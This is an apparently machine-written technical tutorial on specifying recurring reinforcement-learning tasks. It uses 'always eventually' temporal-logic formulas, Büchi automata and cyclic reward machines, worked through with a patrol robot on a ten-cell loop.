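# Specifying recurring goals for reinforcement learning: "always eventually" formulas and reward machines that restart after each cycle

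## Recurring tasks and the tools for describing them

A recurring task is one whose subgoals an agent must keep achieving forever. For example, a robot might patrol three locations, A, B and C. It needs 1 step to travel between A and B, 4 between B and C, and 5 between C and A, so a full lap (A to B to C and back to A) takes 10 steps. Because the laps never end, the robot has as much work ahead of it at step 1,000 as it had at the start. A robot sent to fetch a parcel from C, by contrast, can stop once it has the parcel, and its owner can then judge whether the job is done. Servers that answer requests and vehicles that make continual deliveries also have recurring tasks.

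Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward it receives at each step. Someone has to write the rule that produces this reward, and the rule is easy to get wrong when the task has no end. One remedy is to state the task in a language with an exact meaning, then derive the reward from that statement. This requires a model of the agent's world, a logic for describing infinite behaviour, and finite-state machines that track the behaviour as it unfolds.

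### The patrol as a decision process

The standard model of the agent's world is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

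The patrol corridor is a closed loop of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9 clockwise, with A at cell 0, B at cell 1 and C at cell 5. At each step the robot moves one cell clockwise or anticlockwise. The process has ten states and two actions, and every move succeeds with probability 1. The definitions also allow for wheels that slip, in which case p might give a clockwise move a 0.9 chance of advancing the robot and a 0.1 chance of leaving it where it was.

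A policy π(a | s) gives, for each state, a probability for each action. "Always go clockwise" is a policy, and "toss a coin at every cell" is another. The usual measure of a policy is its expected discounted return, the average over chance of

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first step. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that the robot starts at A, always goes clockwise, and receives 1 whenever it gets back to A. The reward arrives on steps 10, 20, 30 and so on. With γ = 0.9 the first lap contributes 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.387, the second 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.135 and the third about 0.047. The whole infinite series comes to 0.9⁹ / (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.595. With γ = 1 the sum would grow without bound.

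An episode is a stretch of interaction that ends, after which the environment resets and the agent tries again. The parcel job divides naturally into episodes, one per parcel. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) gives running a maze and playing tic-tac-toe as examples of episodic tasks, and contrasts them with continuing tasks such as process control, where the agent learns over a single lifetime. An engineer can split the patrol robot's training into episodes by switching it off after 1,000 steps and carrying it back to A, but the patrol task itself has no such endpoint.

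One formula for the return can cover both episodic and continuing tasks. In lecture slides for a reinforcement learning course, Machado treats the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and which by the usual convention gives zero reward. The sum may then run over infinitely many steps or leave rewards undiscounted, "but not both". A patrol never ends, so γ must be below 1 unless the designer replaces the discounted sum with another measure, such as limit-average reward, the long-run reward per step.

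### Labels and temporal operators

A specification is easier to write in the vocabulary of the task than in cell numbers. Atomic propositions link the two. The documentation of Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata, describes them as named Boolean variables, each standing for a simple property that is true or false. The patrol needs only three, "at A", "at B" and "at C", shortened here to A, B and C. A labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions that are true in it. Here L(0) = {A}, L(1) = {B}, L(5) = {C}, and the other seven cells map to the empty set ∅. The value is a set because several propositions can be true at once. For example, with a fourth proposition, "battery low", cell 0 could have the label {A, battery low}, although the state would then have to include the battery level.

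A run of the process is an infinite sequence of states and actions, and the labelling function turns it into an infinite sequence of labels. For the robot that starts at A and always goes clockwise, the sequence is

{A}, {B}, ∅, ∅, ∅, {C}, ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅, {A}, {B}, …

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs, describes such sequences. Its formulas combine propositions with the ordinary connectives ("not" ¬, "and" ∧, "or" ∨) and with operators that refer to later positions. Below, w stands for the whole label sequence and wⁱ for the sequence without its first i labels. A plain proposition such as A is true of w when A belongs to the first label. The table lists the temporal operators, each with a formula that is true of the clockwise run above.

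| Operator | Name | Holds of w exactly when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ holds of w¹ | X B: the robot is at B one step from now |
| ψ U φ | until | φ holds of wⁱ for some i ≥ 0, and ψ holds of wʲ for every j < i | (¬C) U B: the robot reaches B, and is not at C before then |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds of wⁱ for some i ≥ 0 | F C: the robot is at C now or later |
| G φ | always | φ holds of wⁱ for every i ≥ 0 | G ¬(A ∧ B): the robot is never in two places at once |

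*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) treats only the temporal operators X and U as basic. It defines F φ as "true U φ" and G φ as ¬F¬φ, which means that φ never fails.

Since i may be 0, the present counts as part of the future, so F A is true of a robot that starts at A, leaves, and never comes back. This is too weak for a patrol. Putting G in front gives GF A ("always eventually A"), which holds when F A holds of every wⁱ. At every step, the robot is either at A or will be there later. Equivalently, the robot is at A at infinitely many steps.

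### Büchi automata

The definition of GF A refers to the whole infinite future. Connecting it with an agent that acts one step at a time requires a device that reads labels as they arrive and has finite memory, such as the Büchi automaton, which J. Richard Büchi introduced in the early 1960s. A Büchi automaton has a finite set of states, a start state, transitions between states according to the label read, and a set of transitions marked as accepting. It accepts an infinite run if the run takes accepting transitions infinitely often.

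For GF A two states are enough. Call them "seen", for when the last label contained A, and "waiting", for when it did not.

| Current state | Label contains A | Label does not contain A |
|---|---|---|
| seen (start) | stay in seen, accepting | go to waiting |
| waiting | go to seen, accepting | stay in waiting |

On the clockwise patrol, the automaton takes an accepting transition on every tenth label forever, so it accepts the run. If the robot completes three laps and then shuttles between cells 5 and 6 forever, the automaton takes only finitely many accepting transitions and rejects the run. The first million steps of a run don't determine whether the automaton accepts it.

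This table marks transitions, but much of the literature marks states instead. *Growing an ω-Automaton Library* (Duret-Lutz, 2025) shows the state-marked automaton that Spot produces for GF A, which has the same two states and four moves, with "seen" as the accepting state. *Transition-based vs stated-based acceptance for automata over infinite words* (Casares, 2025) traces marking states back to Büchi's own work and argues against the practice. Any automaton with marked states can be converted to one with marked transitions without adding states, but the opposite conversion can require more. For GF A, the table's two rows have the same destinations and marks, so they could merge into one state with two loops, of which only the loop for A is accepting. With marked states they cannot merge, because the automaton needs an accepting state to accept any run and a non-accepting state to reject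 runs that visit A only finitely often. *On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (2022) uses this argument for a related language.

The automaton for GF A is also deterministic, meaning that the current state and the label determine the next state. FG A ("from some point on, always A") has no deterministic Büchi automaton, so Hahn and colleagues had to use automata with limited nondeterminism to cover such formulas.

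### Reward machines

A Büchi automaton accepts or rejects an infinite run as a whole, but a learning agent needs a reward at every step, which a reward machine supplies. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea. A programmer writes the reward function but usually gives it to the agent as a black box, and the agent might learn faster if it had access to the stages inside the function. One of the paper's first examples was a patrol of four locations, where the machine returns to its start state after the fourth.

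The definition now in general use comes from a longer paper, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, which appeared in a journal in 2022. Given a set of propositions, a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ in U is the start state.
- F is a finite set of terminal states, separate from U. (The letter has nothing to do with the temporal operator.)
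- δᵤ is the transition function. It takes a machine state and a label and returns the next machine state, which may be a terminal one.
- δᵣ is the reward function. In a "simple" reward machine it takes a machine state and a label and returns a number. In the general form it takes only the machine state and returns a whole reward function r(s, a, s′), which then applies to the step just taken.

As a first example, suppose the robot has a task that ends: it must go to B, then to C. The machine has two states, u₀ (B comes next) and u₁ (C comes next), and one terminal state t. In u₀, a label containing B moves the machine to u₁ and gives a reward of 0. In u₁, a label containing C moves it to t, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Any other label leaves the state unchanged and gives a reward of 0. A machine for a task that never ends has no terminal states (F = ∅), so it always has a next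 state in U and can keep giving rewards.

The 2018 version had no terminal states. When a task was finished, the machine moved into a state that it never left and that gave no reward. Simple machines in that version also assigned one fixed reward to each pair of states, so a simple machine with a single state gave the same reward at every step. Under the later definition, a single state can give a reward of 1 for labels that contain A and 0 for all others.

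Finite memory limits both versions. A reward machine can distinguish only finitely many kinds of history, so it can reward every third lap, but it cannot give a reward of n for the nth lap as n grows without bound. Toro Icarte and colleagues mention counting visits to a state as an example of what a reward machine cannot do.

### Why the agent must see the machine state

In the task "B, then C", moving from cell 4 to cell 5, where C is, earns a reward of 1 if the robot has already been to B and 0 if it has not. No function r(s, a, s′) of cells and actions can return both values for the same move, so the reward is not Markovian with respect to the cells. It becomes Markovian when the state includes the machine state as well as the cell, because u₀ and u₁ record whether the robot has been to B, and the reward depends on nothing else in the past.

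The choice of action also depends on the machine's state. Suppose the robot starts at cell 3 with the machine in u₀. The quickest solution is to go 2 steps anticlockwise to B and then 4 steps clockwise to C, passing through cell 3 in both directions. A policy that fixes one direction per cell cannot follow this route. The best such policy goes anticlockwise throughout, which takes 8 steps. If the policy instead sends the robot clockwise at B, the robot reaches cell 2, where the policy sends it anticlockwise again, and it shuttles between cells 1 and 2 forever.

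The solution is the product, a decision process whose states are pairs ⟨s, u⟩ of an environment state and a machine state. An action moves the robot from s to s′ with the original probability p(s′ | s, a), and the machine moves in the same step to u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)). Every other next pair has probability 0. Here is the part of the product that the quick route uses, with the route's moves in bold.

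| Pair | Clockwise | Anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨3, u₀⟩ | ⟨4, u₀⟩ | **⟨2, u₀⟩** |
| ⟨2, u₀⟩ | ⟨3, u₀⟩ | **⟨1, u₁⟩** |
| ⟨1, u₁⟩ | **⟨2, u₁⟩** | ⟨0, u₁⟩ |
| ⟨2, u₁⟩ | **⟨3, u₁⟩** | ⟨1, u₁⟩ |
| ⟨3, u₁⟩ | **⟨4, u₁⟩** | ⟨2, u₁⟩ |
| ⟨4, u₁⟩ | **⟨5, t⟩, reward 1** | ⟨3, u₁⟩ |

Cell 3 now appears as two different states, and a policy can choose a direction for each. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy earns the same expected discounted return in the product as in the original process with the machine attached. An algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, therefore runs on the pairs without modification. The table of estimates is larger, though, because ten cells and a machine with three states make up to 30 pairs, each with its own values to learn.

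Kazemi and colleagues pair a decision process with a Büchi automaton in much the same way, and a product transition is accepting when its automaton part is. Their automaton reads the label of the state the agent is leaving, so the starting location counts as a visit, whereas a reward machine reads the label of the state the agent enters, so the starting location does not count. This difference doesn't matter for GF A, because one extra visit doesn't change whether A is visited infinitely often. It does matter for a reward machine whose first transition requires A, because a robot that starts at A has to leave and come back before the machine changes state.

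## What "always eventually" requires and what it leaves open

GF p holds for a label sequence when, for every step i ≥ 0, there is a step j ≥ i whose label contains p. No single j works for every i, because the condition also applies at step j + 1 and so requires a later step whose label contains p.

The patrol robot moves at every step, so it can never stay at A, and comparing GF p with related formulas requires a different proposition. Let p be "the robot's lamp is on", with 1 denoting a step when the lamp is on and 0 a step when it is off.

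| Run | F p | GF p | FG p | G p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 0 0 0 … (on once, then off forever) | true | false | false | false |
| 1 0 1 0 1 0 … (on at every second step) | true | true | false | false |
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 … (off for three steps, then on forever) | true | true | true | false |
| 1 1 1 1 1 1 … (always on) | true | true | true | true |

Each formula implies the ones to its left. For example, if the lamp is on from step n onwards, then for any i we can take j to be the later of i and n, so FG p implies GF p. The negation of GF p is FG ¬p, which means that the lamp stays off from some step onwards.

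### Several subgoals, and requests

The patrol task is GF A ∧ GF B ∧ GF C. Putting the conjunction inside the operators, as in GF (A ∧ B ∧ C), would require the robot to be in three places at once, infinitely often, while GF (A ∨ B ∨ C) is true of a robot that shuttles between A and B and never visits C. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from temporal-logic tasks, includes a similar task in which the agent must visit five letters on a grid infinitely often and never touch six others.

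Other recurring tasks need to be done only when requested. The usual formula for a server is G(request → F served), which means that whenever "request" is true, "served" is true at that step or later. A run with no requests satisfies this formula even if "served" is never true. A single "served" can also answer any number of earlier requests, so one at step 10 is enough for requests at steps 1 to 9. If requests keep arriving forever, the formula implies GF served.

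Maoz and Ringert (2019) use both forms to describe a Lego forklift in *Spectra*, a language for specifying controllers. They assume that whenever the forklift is waiting for its lift to finish, an acknowledgement eventually arrives. They write the requirement "always keep on delivering cargo" as GF of the condition that the forklift drops its cargo, an obstacle blocks it, or someone has pressed the emergency switch. They had to weaken the requirement this way because obstacles might keep coming back. If they do, the forklift can satisfy the formula without delivering anything.

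### Order, gaps and frequency

The conjunction GF A ∧ GF B ∧ GF C does not specify the order of visits. The robot can go round clockwise (A, B, C) or anticlockwise (A, C, B), or walk from A through B to C and back the same way. Each route takes 10 steps. A robot that runs between A and B a thousand times before each trip to C also satisfies the formula.

Nesting the operators, as in GF (A ∧ F (B ∧ F C)), does not enforce the order, because the nested formula is equivalent to the plain conjunction. If the robot visits every location infinitely often, then after any step it will later visit A, then B, then C, whatever it does in between. The anticlockwise robot therefore satisfies the nested formula too. Enforcing an order requires a machine that tracks which subgoal comes next and reacts to visits out of turn.

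The formula also doesn't limit the gaps between visits. Suppose the lamp is on at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For every i there is a power of two at or beyond i, so GF p holds. At one step per second, the lamp stays dark for more than a year between steps 2²⁵ and 2²⁶. The patrol robot can produce similar gaps by shuttling between C and the next cell for longer on each lap. Translating the formula into an automaton doesn't limit them either. Almagor, Hirshfeld and Kupferman (2010) point out in *Promptness in ω-regular automata* that acceptance puts no bound on the number of transitions between successive visits to the accepting states.

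For the same reason, the formula doesn't distinguish frequent visits from rare ones. It is equally true of a robot that reaches A every 10 steps and of one that takes 10,000. The doubling lamp is on at only 20 of the first million steps, and the fraction of steps when it is on tends to zero. Kazemi and colleagues describe a policy that satisfies GF a with longer and longer gaps between visits, and the visits don't lower its average reward.

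Leaving the gaps between occurrences of A unbounded has advantages. Chatterjee and Fijalkow (2011) note in *Finitary Languages* that the truth of an "always eventually" formula does not depend on how finely one divides time. If a simulator splits each robot move into ten smaller ones, GF A needs no change, whereas a limit of 10 steps would have to become 100. The formula also lets the designer ignore complicated details of timing. However, they add that a system can satisfy the formula and still be useless in practice.

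### Bounded and prompt recurrence

A designer who cares about the wait can set an upper limit on it. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, in *From Liveness to Promptness*, write F≤k p for "p holds now or within the next k steps". This is shorthand for nested next operators, so F≤2 p means p ∨ X(p ∨ X p). The requirement to be at A at least once in every k consecutive steps is then G F≤k−1 A.

The clockwise patrol meets this requirement for A, B and C with k = 10. So do the other two ten-step circuits, because the bound doesn't set an order either. No policy can meet all three requirements with k = 9. A and C are five steps apart in both directions, so a robot that goes from C to A and back spends at least nine consecutive steps away from C.

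A finite run can violate the bounded form. With k = 10, the violation is permanent once the robot has spent ten consecutive steps away from A. A deterministic automaton that detects this must count the steps since the last visit. It needs one state for each count from 0 to k − 1 and another for failure, which makes 11 states for k = 10, whereas GF A needs at most two. With separate counters for A, B and C, the automaton can need as many as 10³ + 1 = 1,001 states. Its product with the ten cells has up to 10,010 pairs, although the robot can never reach most of them.

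Kupferman and colleagues see two drawbacks in the bounded form. A large k makes the automaton large, and the designer must know k in advance, even though the achievable wait may depend on a system that nobody has built yet. They say that in practice engineers write F p when they mean F≤k p for some k that is unknown or too large to write down.

There is a middle course, which is to require that a bound exists without naming it. Alur and Henzinger, in *Finitary Fairness*, proposed this for schedulers, the programs that share a processor among several processes, on the ground that the standard definition of fairness "often is unnecessarily weak". The change from GF p lies in the order of the quantifiers:

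- GF p: for every i there is a d such that p holds at step i + d.
- Finitary recurrence: there is a b such that for every i, p holds at step i + d for some d ≤ b.

Chatterjee and Fijalkow state the second condition in terms of the wait at step i, which is the number of steps from i to the next p. The wait is 0 if p holds at i, and infinite if p never holds from i onward. A run satisfies finitary recurrence if the limit superior of the waits is finite. On the clockwise patrol, the wait for A never exceeds 9. For the doubling lamp, the wait at the step after 2ⁿ is 2ⁿ − 1, which grows without bound, so this run satisfies GF p but not its finitary form.

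No Büchi automaton accepts exactly the runs with finitary recurrence. In *Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009) state this as the fact that finitary objectives are not ω-regular, where the ω-regular languages are those that Büchi automata accept. These languages are closed under complement and intersection, so if such an automaton existed, another Büchi automaton would accept exactly the runs in which p recurs forever with unbounded gaps. Any Büchi automaton that accepts at least one run also accepts a run that ends in a fixed block repeated forever. If p recurs forever in such a run, its gaps are bounded, which is a contradiction.

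Kupferman and colleagues apply the bound to a whole system instead of a single run. Their logic, PROMPT-LTL, adds a "prompt eventually" operator, and a system satisfies a formula if the same bound k works for all its runs. This difference matters even for a goal that the system has to reach only once. In their example, q holds in the first state, where the system may loop indefinitely. It may also leave that state, pass through one state where q fails, and then stay forever in a state where q holds. Every run satisfies FG q, but no single k limits how long the runs take to reach the point after which q never fails.

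Prompt goals must come true within a bounded number of steps. Questions about them can be reduced to ordinary LTL by colouring the steps of a run green and red. The colours must alternate forever, which is itself a recurrence condition (GF green ∧ GF ¬green), and every prompt goal must come true within two blocks of colour. The reduction also requires a proof that the blocks have bounded length, which the finite size of the system helps to provide.

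The same argument gives a bound for GF p. Suppose a controller and its world have n combined states, and every possible run satisfies GF p. If p failed for n + 1 consecutive steps, some state would occur twice during those steps. The system could then repeat the loop between the two occurrences forever, which would violate GF p. So p never fails for more than n steps in a row, and a controller needs unlimited memory for the gaps to keep growing forever. For example, a robot on the ten-cell corridor with two memory states and a deterministic policy has at most 20 combined states. If it keeps returning to A forever, it never stays away for more than 20 steps.

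The argument depends on *every* run satisfying the formula, and chance can break this condition. If the wheels slip on a tenth of all moves, leaving the robot in place, the clockwise robot still visits A infinitely often with probability 1, and a lap takes about 11.1 steps on average. But for any k, the robot will, with probability 1, eventually slip more than k times in a row while away from A. Every fixed bound on the wait therefore fails eventually, and the finitary form fails too. When moves can fail at random, the average wait is more useful than the longest.

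### What a finite run can show

No finite run can confirm or refute GF A, because after any number of steps the robot can still either keep visiting A or stay away for good. A finite run can refute the bounded form but cannot confirm it.

Experimenters therefore need another measure. Guo and colleagues set the success rate at zero for all tasks with an infinite horizon and count visits to accepting states instead. On the recurrence task with letters on a grid, the GenZ-LTL method averaged 49.5 visits per run and GCRL-LTL averaged 2.2, counting only runs in which the agent touched no forbidden letter. They could measure violations directly, because a finite run can show that an agent has touched a forbidden letter. Agents did so in 3 percent of GenZ-LTL's runs and 56 percent of GCRL-LTL's. The number of visits is a sensible score, but it gives more credit for frequent visits, and the formula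 does not.

One can also evaluate the formula on the finite run itself. Maoz and Ringert define truth at each position, and their definition still works if the positions end at a last step n. GF p then requires that for every i ≤ n, p holds at some j with i ≤ j ≤ n. When i = n, j must also be n, so p must hold at the last step. If it does, j = n also works for every earlier i. Over finite traces, GF p is therefore equivalent to "p holds at the last step", and so is FG p, by similar reasoning.

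This makes it a poor test of a patrol. A robot that starts at A and goes clockwise for 1,000 steps finishes at A and passes. If it takes one more step, it fails, even though it has completed the same 100 laps. The conjunction GF A ∧ GF B ∧ GF C is impossible to satisfy, because it requires the robot to finish at A, B and C at once. The response form keeps more of its meaning, since G(request → F served) then means that the server answers every request before the run ends. For a patrol in episodes, a required number of laps is a better specification.

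### Recurrence in the hierarchy of temporal properties

Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck introduced a classification of temporal properties in 1985, which Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli later described in detail. *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (Esparza, Rubio and Sickert, 2023) defines its classes using the prefixes (finite beginnings) of a run. A property belongs to one of the four basic classes if that class's condition in the table holds for some set L of finite sequences. The other two classes combine these with "and" and "or".

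| Class | A run has the property exactly when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | all its prefixes are in L | G F≤9 A |
| Guarantee | at least one prefix is in L | F C |
| Obligation | (combinations of safety and guarantee) | F C ∧ G ¬(battery empty) |
| Recurrence | infinitely many prefixes are in L | GF A |
| Persistence | all but finitely many prefixes are in L | FG A |
| Reactivity | (combinations of recurrence and persistence) | GF A ∧ FG (lamp on) |

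The reactivity class contains every property that LTL can express. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) illustrates the class with a formula of the same form as the last example.

For GF A, L contains the finite sequences whose last label includes A. For the response form, it contains the sequences that leave no request unanswered. The conjunction GF A ∧ GF B ∧ GF C is also a recurrence property, and its L can contain the sequences whose last step completes a round of visits to A, B and C, with each round counted afresh. A finite machine can recognise each of these sets as the labels arrive, and marking each transition after which the sequence so far is in L gives a deterministic Büchi automaton. FG A has no such automaton because it is not a recurrence property.

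Finitary recurrence is a persistence property. Let L contain the finite sequences whose last step does not set a new record for the longest stretch without p. If the gaps between occurrences of p are bounded, a run sets only finitely many records, so all but finitely many of its prefixes are in L. If the gaps are unbounded, or p stops occurring, it sets infinitely many. No finite machine can recognise L, because the record can be arbitrarily large. Chatterjee and Fijalkow prove a matching result in topology, placing Büchi conditions in the class Π₂ and finitary ones in its dual, Σ₂.

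### Fairness properties and their automata

A second classification concerns what happens when one changes the beginning of a run. A *liveness* property is one that any finite sequence can still go on to satisfy. Kazemi and colleagues also define three other kinds of property:

- An *absolute liveness* property is one that at least one run has, and that a run keeps when one adds any finite sequence in front of it. A formula φ that some run satisfies expresses such a property exactly when φ is equivalent to F φ.
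- A *stable* property is one that a run keeps when one deletes any finite beginning, so that φ is equivalent to G φ.
- A *fairness* property is both. The word comes from scheduling, where a fair scheduler never neglects a process forever.

GF p is a fairness property because adding or deleting finitely many steps doesn't change whether p holds infinitely often. The same is true of the patrol conjunction and FG p. F A is an absolute liveness property but isn't stable, because if the robot visits A only at step 0, deleting that step makes the formula false. The response form and the bounded form are stable, but adding steps at the start can make them false. An unanswered request added before a run with no services violates the response form, and ten added steps without A violate the bounded form.

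These definitions also explain in general why finite runs decide so little. Any finite sequence can be extended to a run that has a given absolute liveness property, so no finite run can refute such a property. Kazemi and colleagues cite a result by Sistla that the complement of a stable property is an absolute liveness property, unless every run has the stable property. No finite run can refute that complement, so none can confirm the stable property. Therefore, no finite run can confirm or refute a fairness property that excludes at least one run.

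Kazemi and colleagues also deduce that a deterministic automaton accepts a fairness property exactly when all its reachable states accept the same language, meaning that the automaton would accept the same runs if it started in any of them. For one direction of the proof, let the finite sequence u take the automaton from its start state q₀ to a state q.

1. Suppose the automaton accepts a run w from q₀. By absolute liveness it also accepts u followed by w. Being deterministic, it must be in q after reading u, so it accepts w from q.
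2. Suppose it accepts w from q. Then it accepts u followed by w from q₀. By stability one can delete u, so it accepts w from q₀.

In the two-state automaton for GF A, the states "seen" and "waiting" both accept exactly the runs that visit A infinitely often. In the counting automaton for the bounded form, the state reached after nine steps without A accepts only runs that begin at A, and the failure state accepts nothing. Determinism matters in the first step, as an example from Kazemi and colleagues shows. Their nondeterministic automaton for FG a has an accepting state that accepts only runs satisfying G a.

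A fairness property therefore never needs a state of permanent failure or permanent success. Kazemi and colleagues show that any fairness property with a deterministic Büchi automaton has one in which every state can reach every other.

States that accept the same language cannot always be merged, because the automaton may need them to track when a round is complete. Consider an automaton for the patrol that waits for A, then B, then C, and takes an accepting transition when the robot reaches C. All three states accept GF A ∧ GF B ∧ GF C. Merging them would leave one state with a loop for each label. If the loop for C were accepting, the automaton would accept a run in which the robot visits only C, and the same holds for A and B.

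## Reward machines that restart after each full cycle

An automaton that waits for each subgoal in turn needs only small changes to become a reward machine. It keeps its states, and its accepting transition gives a reward of 1. Kazemi and colleagues start the same way. They keep the automaton's structure and attach a positive reward to every accepting transition.

The designer must still decide where in the cycle the machine begins. The robot's starting location doesn't count as a visit, so a machine that required A first would not reward a robot moving clockwise until step 15. The patrol machine instead requires B first and counts the lap as complete when the robot returns to A.

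### The patrol machine

The machine has three states, each named after the subgoal it waits for.

| Current state | Label that changes the state | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait-B (start) | any label containing B | wait-C | 0 |
| wait-C | any label containing C | wait-A | 0 |
| wait-A | any label containing A | wait-B | 1 |

Every other label leaves the state unchanged and gives a reward of 0. There is no terminal state. The transition in the last row gives the reward for the completed lap and returns the machine to the start state, so the next lap can be rewarded too. The machine is lenient because it ignores subgoals reached out of order.

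A robot moving clockwise reaches B at step 1, C at step 5 and A at step 10, when the machine gives a reward of 1. The robot reaches A and receives the same reward again at steps 20, 30 and so on.

If the robot shuttles between A and B, it reaches B at step 1 and the machine moves to wait-C. Every later label is {A} or {B}, so the machine stays in wait-C forever and never gives a reward. Rewarding each return to A would instead have given this robot a reward every second step.

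The anticlockwise robot meets the subgoals in the order C, B, A.

| Step | Label | State after the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | {C} | wait-B | 0 |
| 9 | {B} | wait-C | 0 |
| 10 | {A} | wait-C | 0 |
| 15 | {C} | wait-A | 0 |
| 19 | {B} | wait-A | 0 |
| 20 | {A} | wait-B | 1 |

After 20 steps the robot and the machine are both back where they started, but the robot has made two circuits while the machine has counted one lap.

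### Infinitely many laps and "always eventually"

The lenient machine gives a reward infinitely often exactly when the run satisfies GF A ∧ GF B ∧ GF C. The proof works for any list of subgoals p₁, …, pₙ. Let the machine have states u₁, …, uₙ, and let it move from uᵢ to the next state when the label contains pᵢ. The next state after uₙ is u₁, and that transition gives a reward of 1.

1. Suppose the machine closes infinitely many laps. The only way round the cycle passes through every state, so each lap includes a step at which the machine leaves uᵢ, and the label at that step contains pᵢ. Different laps use different steps. Each pᵢ is therefore true at infinitely many steps.
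2. Suppose each pᵢ is true at infinitely many steps. Whatever state uᵢ the machine is in, a later label will contain pᵢ, and the first such label moves the machine on. The machine therefore never gets stuck, and every n moves close a lap. It closes infinitely many.

The second half also bounds the wait for a reward. If every subgoal occurs at least once in any w consecutive steps, the machine leaves each state within w steps and completes a lap at least once every n × w steps. On the anticlockwise patrol, w is 10, which guarantees a lap at least every 30 steps, and a lap actually takes 20.

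The proof holds for any order the designer chooses. A machine that waits for C, then B, then A completes infinitely many cycles on exactly the same runs as one that waits for A, then B, then C.

### The same construction in automata theory

Automata theorists have long used this cycle of waiting states to simplify acceptance conditions. A *generalised* Büchi automaton has several sets of accepting transitions, and accepts a run that takes a transition from each set infinitely often. Such an automaton needs only one state for the patrol, with a loop for each label. The loops for A, B and C belong to three different accepting sets.

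Dziadek, Fahrenberg and Schlehuber-Caissier (2022), in *ω-Regular Energy Problems*, use such automata to model systems with limited energy. In their main example, a satellite must never run out of battery and must also keep returning to some work, such as sending data to Earth. Each further job can have a colour of its own. Their search algorithm handles only one colour, so they first convert the automaton with what they call the standard counting construction:

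- Make k copies of the automaton's states, one for each colour, and call the copies levels 1 to k.
- At level i, a transition that carries colour i leads to level i + 1. Every other transition stays on level i.
- At level k, a transition that carries colour k leads back to level 1. These transitions, and no others, are accepting.

The construction turns the one-state patrol automaton into a reward machine with three states in a cycle. Only the transition back to level 1 gives a reward.

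Dziadek and colleagues prove that the conversion preserves the answer to their problem, but for one direction they mention only that the last colour recurs, which is not sufficient. If the patrol robot keeps leaving A and returning to it without ever visiting B, the last colour recurs but the machine never leaves wait-B. The proof needs every colour to recur, as in the second half of the argument above.

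The construction adds no nondeterminism, which is why deterministic automata of the generalised kind accept no more languages than ordinary deterministic Büchi automata, as *From Muller to Parity and Rabin Automata* (2023) remarks. The price is k times as many states. That is cheap for a plain list of subgoals, but specifications with alternatives can need several counters at once. *Automata with Generalized Rabin Pairs for Probabilistic Model Checking and LTL Synthesis* (2013) works out the cost for

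(FG a ∨ GF b) ∧ (FG c ∨ GF d) ∧ (FG e ∨ GF f).

A run can satisfy this in eight ways, one for each choice of which of b, d and f must recur. Three of these choices require two propositions to recur and one requires all three, so the combined counters multiply the number of states by 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24.

### What a lenient order changes

The order built into a lenient machine affects how often the agent earns a reward, but not which infinite runs earn infinitely many rewards. The clockwise robot earns 1 every 10 steps and the anticlockwise robot earns 1 every 20, although both satisfy GF A ∧ GF B ∧ GF C.

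Visiting the subgoals in reverse order delays each reward, and the delay grows with the number of subgoals. With n subgoals, a robot going backwards must make n − 1 visits to get from the subgoal just credited to the next one in the machine's order. Completing the machine's cycle takes n such advances, or n(n − 1) visits, which is n − 1 full circuits. The forward and reverse routes are the same with two subgoals, but with ten the robot makes nine circuits for each reward.

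Leniency can also leave the agent indifferent between routes that a designer might want to distinguish. A robot that walks from A through B to C and back the same way reaches B at steps 1 and 9, C at step 5 and A at step 10. The machine ignores the second visit to B and gives the reward at step 10, as it does on the clockwise circuit. No route completes a lap faster, because each lap must end at A and include a visit to C, which is five steps from A in either direction.

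### Strict machines

If the order of the subgoals is part of the task, the machine must react when a subgoal is reached out of turn. The simplest reaction is to cancel the lap and return to the start state, but the subgoal that cancels one lap may also be the first subgoal of the next. The machine below accounts for this. It has the same three states, and an empty label leaves the state unchanged.

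| Current state | Label {B} | Label {C} | Label {A} |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait-B (start) | wait-C | wait-B | wait-B |
| wait-C | wait-C | wait-A | wait-B |
| wait-A | wait-C | wait-B | wait-B, reward 1 |

A label of {B} always leads to wait-C, because a visit to B can always begin a new lap. A cruder machine would send every out-of-turn subgoal to wait-B. Suppose the robot reached B, stepped to cell 2, stepped back to B and then completed the circuit correctly. The cruder machine would cancel the lap at the second B without starting a new one, so it would still be in wait-B when the robot reached C and A.

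The strict machine rewards the clockwise robot every 10 steps. It never rewards the anticlockwise robot, which cancels its lap each time by reaching A straight after B. The robot that walks to C and back also gets no reward, because it passes B between C and A.

Infinitely many strict laps imply GF A ∧ GF B ∧ GF C, but the converse no longer holds. The machine gives reward infinitely often exactly when the robot infinitely often visits B, C and A consecutively, with no other subgoal visit in between. This is still a fairness property, because any label containing A puts the machine in wait-B from any state, which erases the effect of earlier steps. A robot can satisfy it even while making a thousand anticlockwise circuits between one correct lap and the next.

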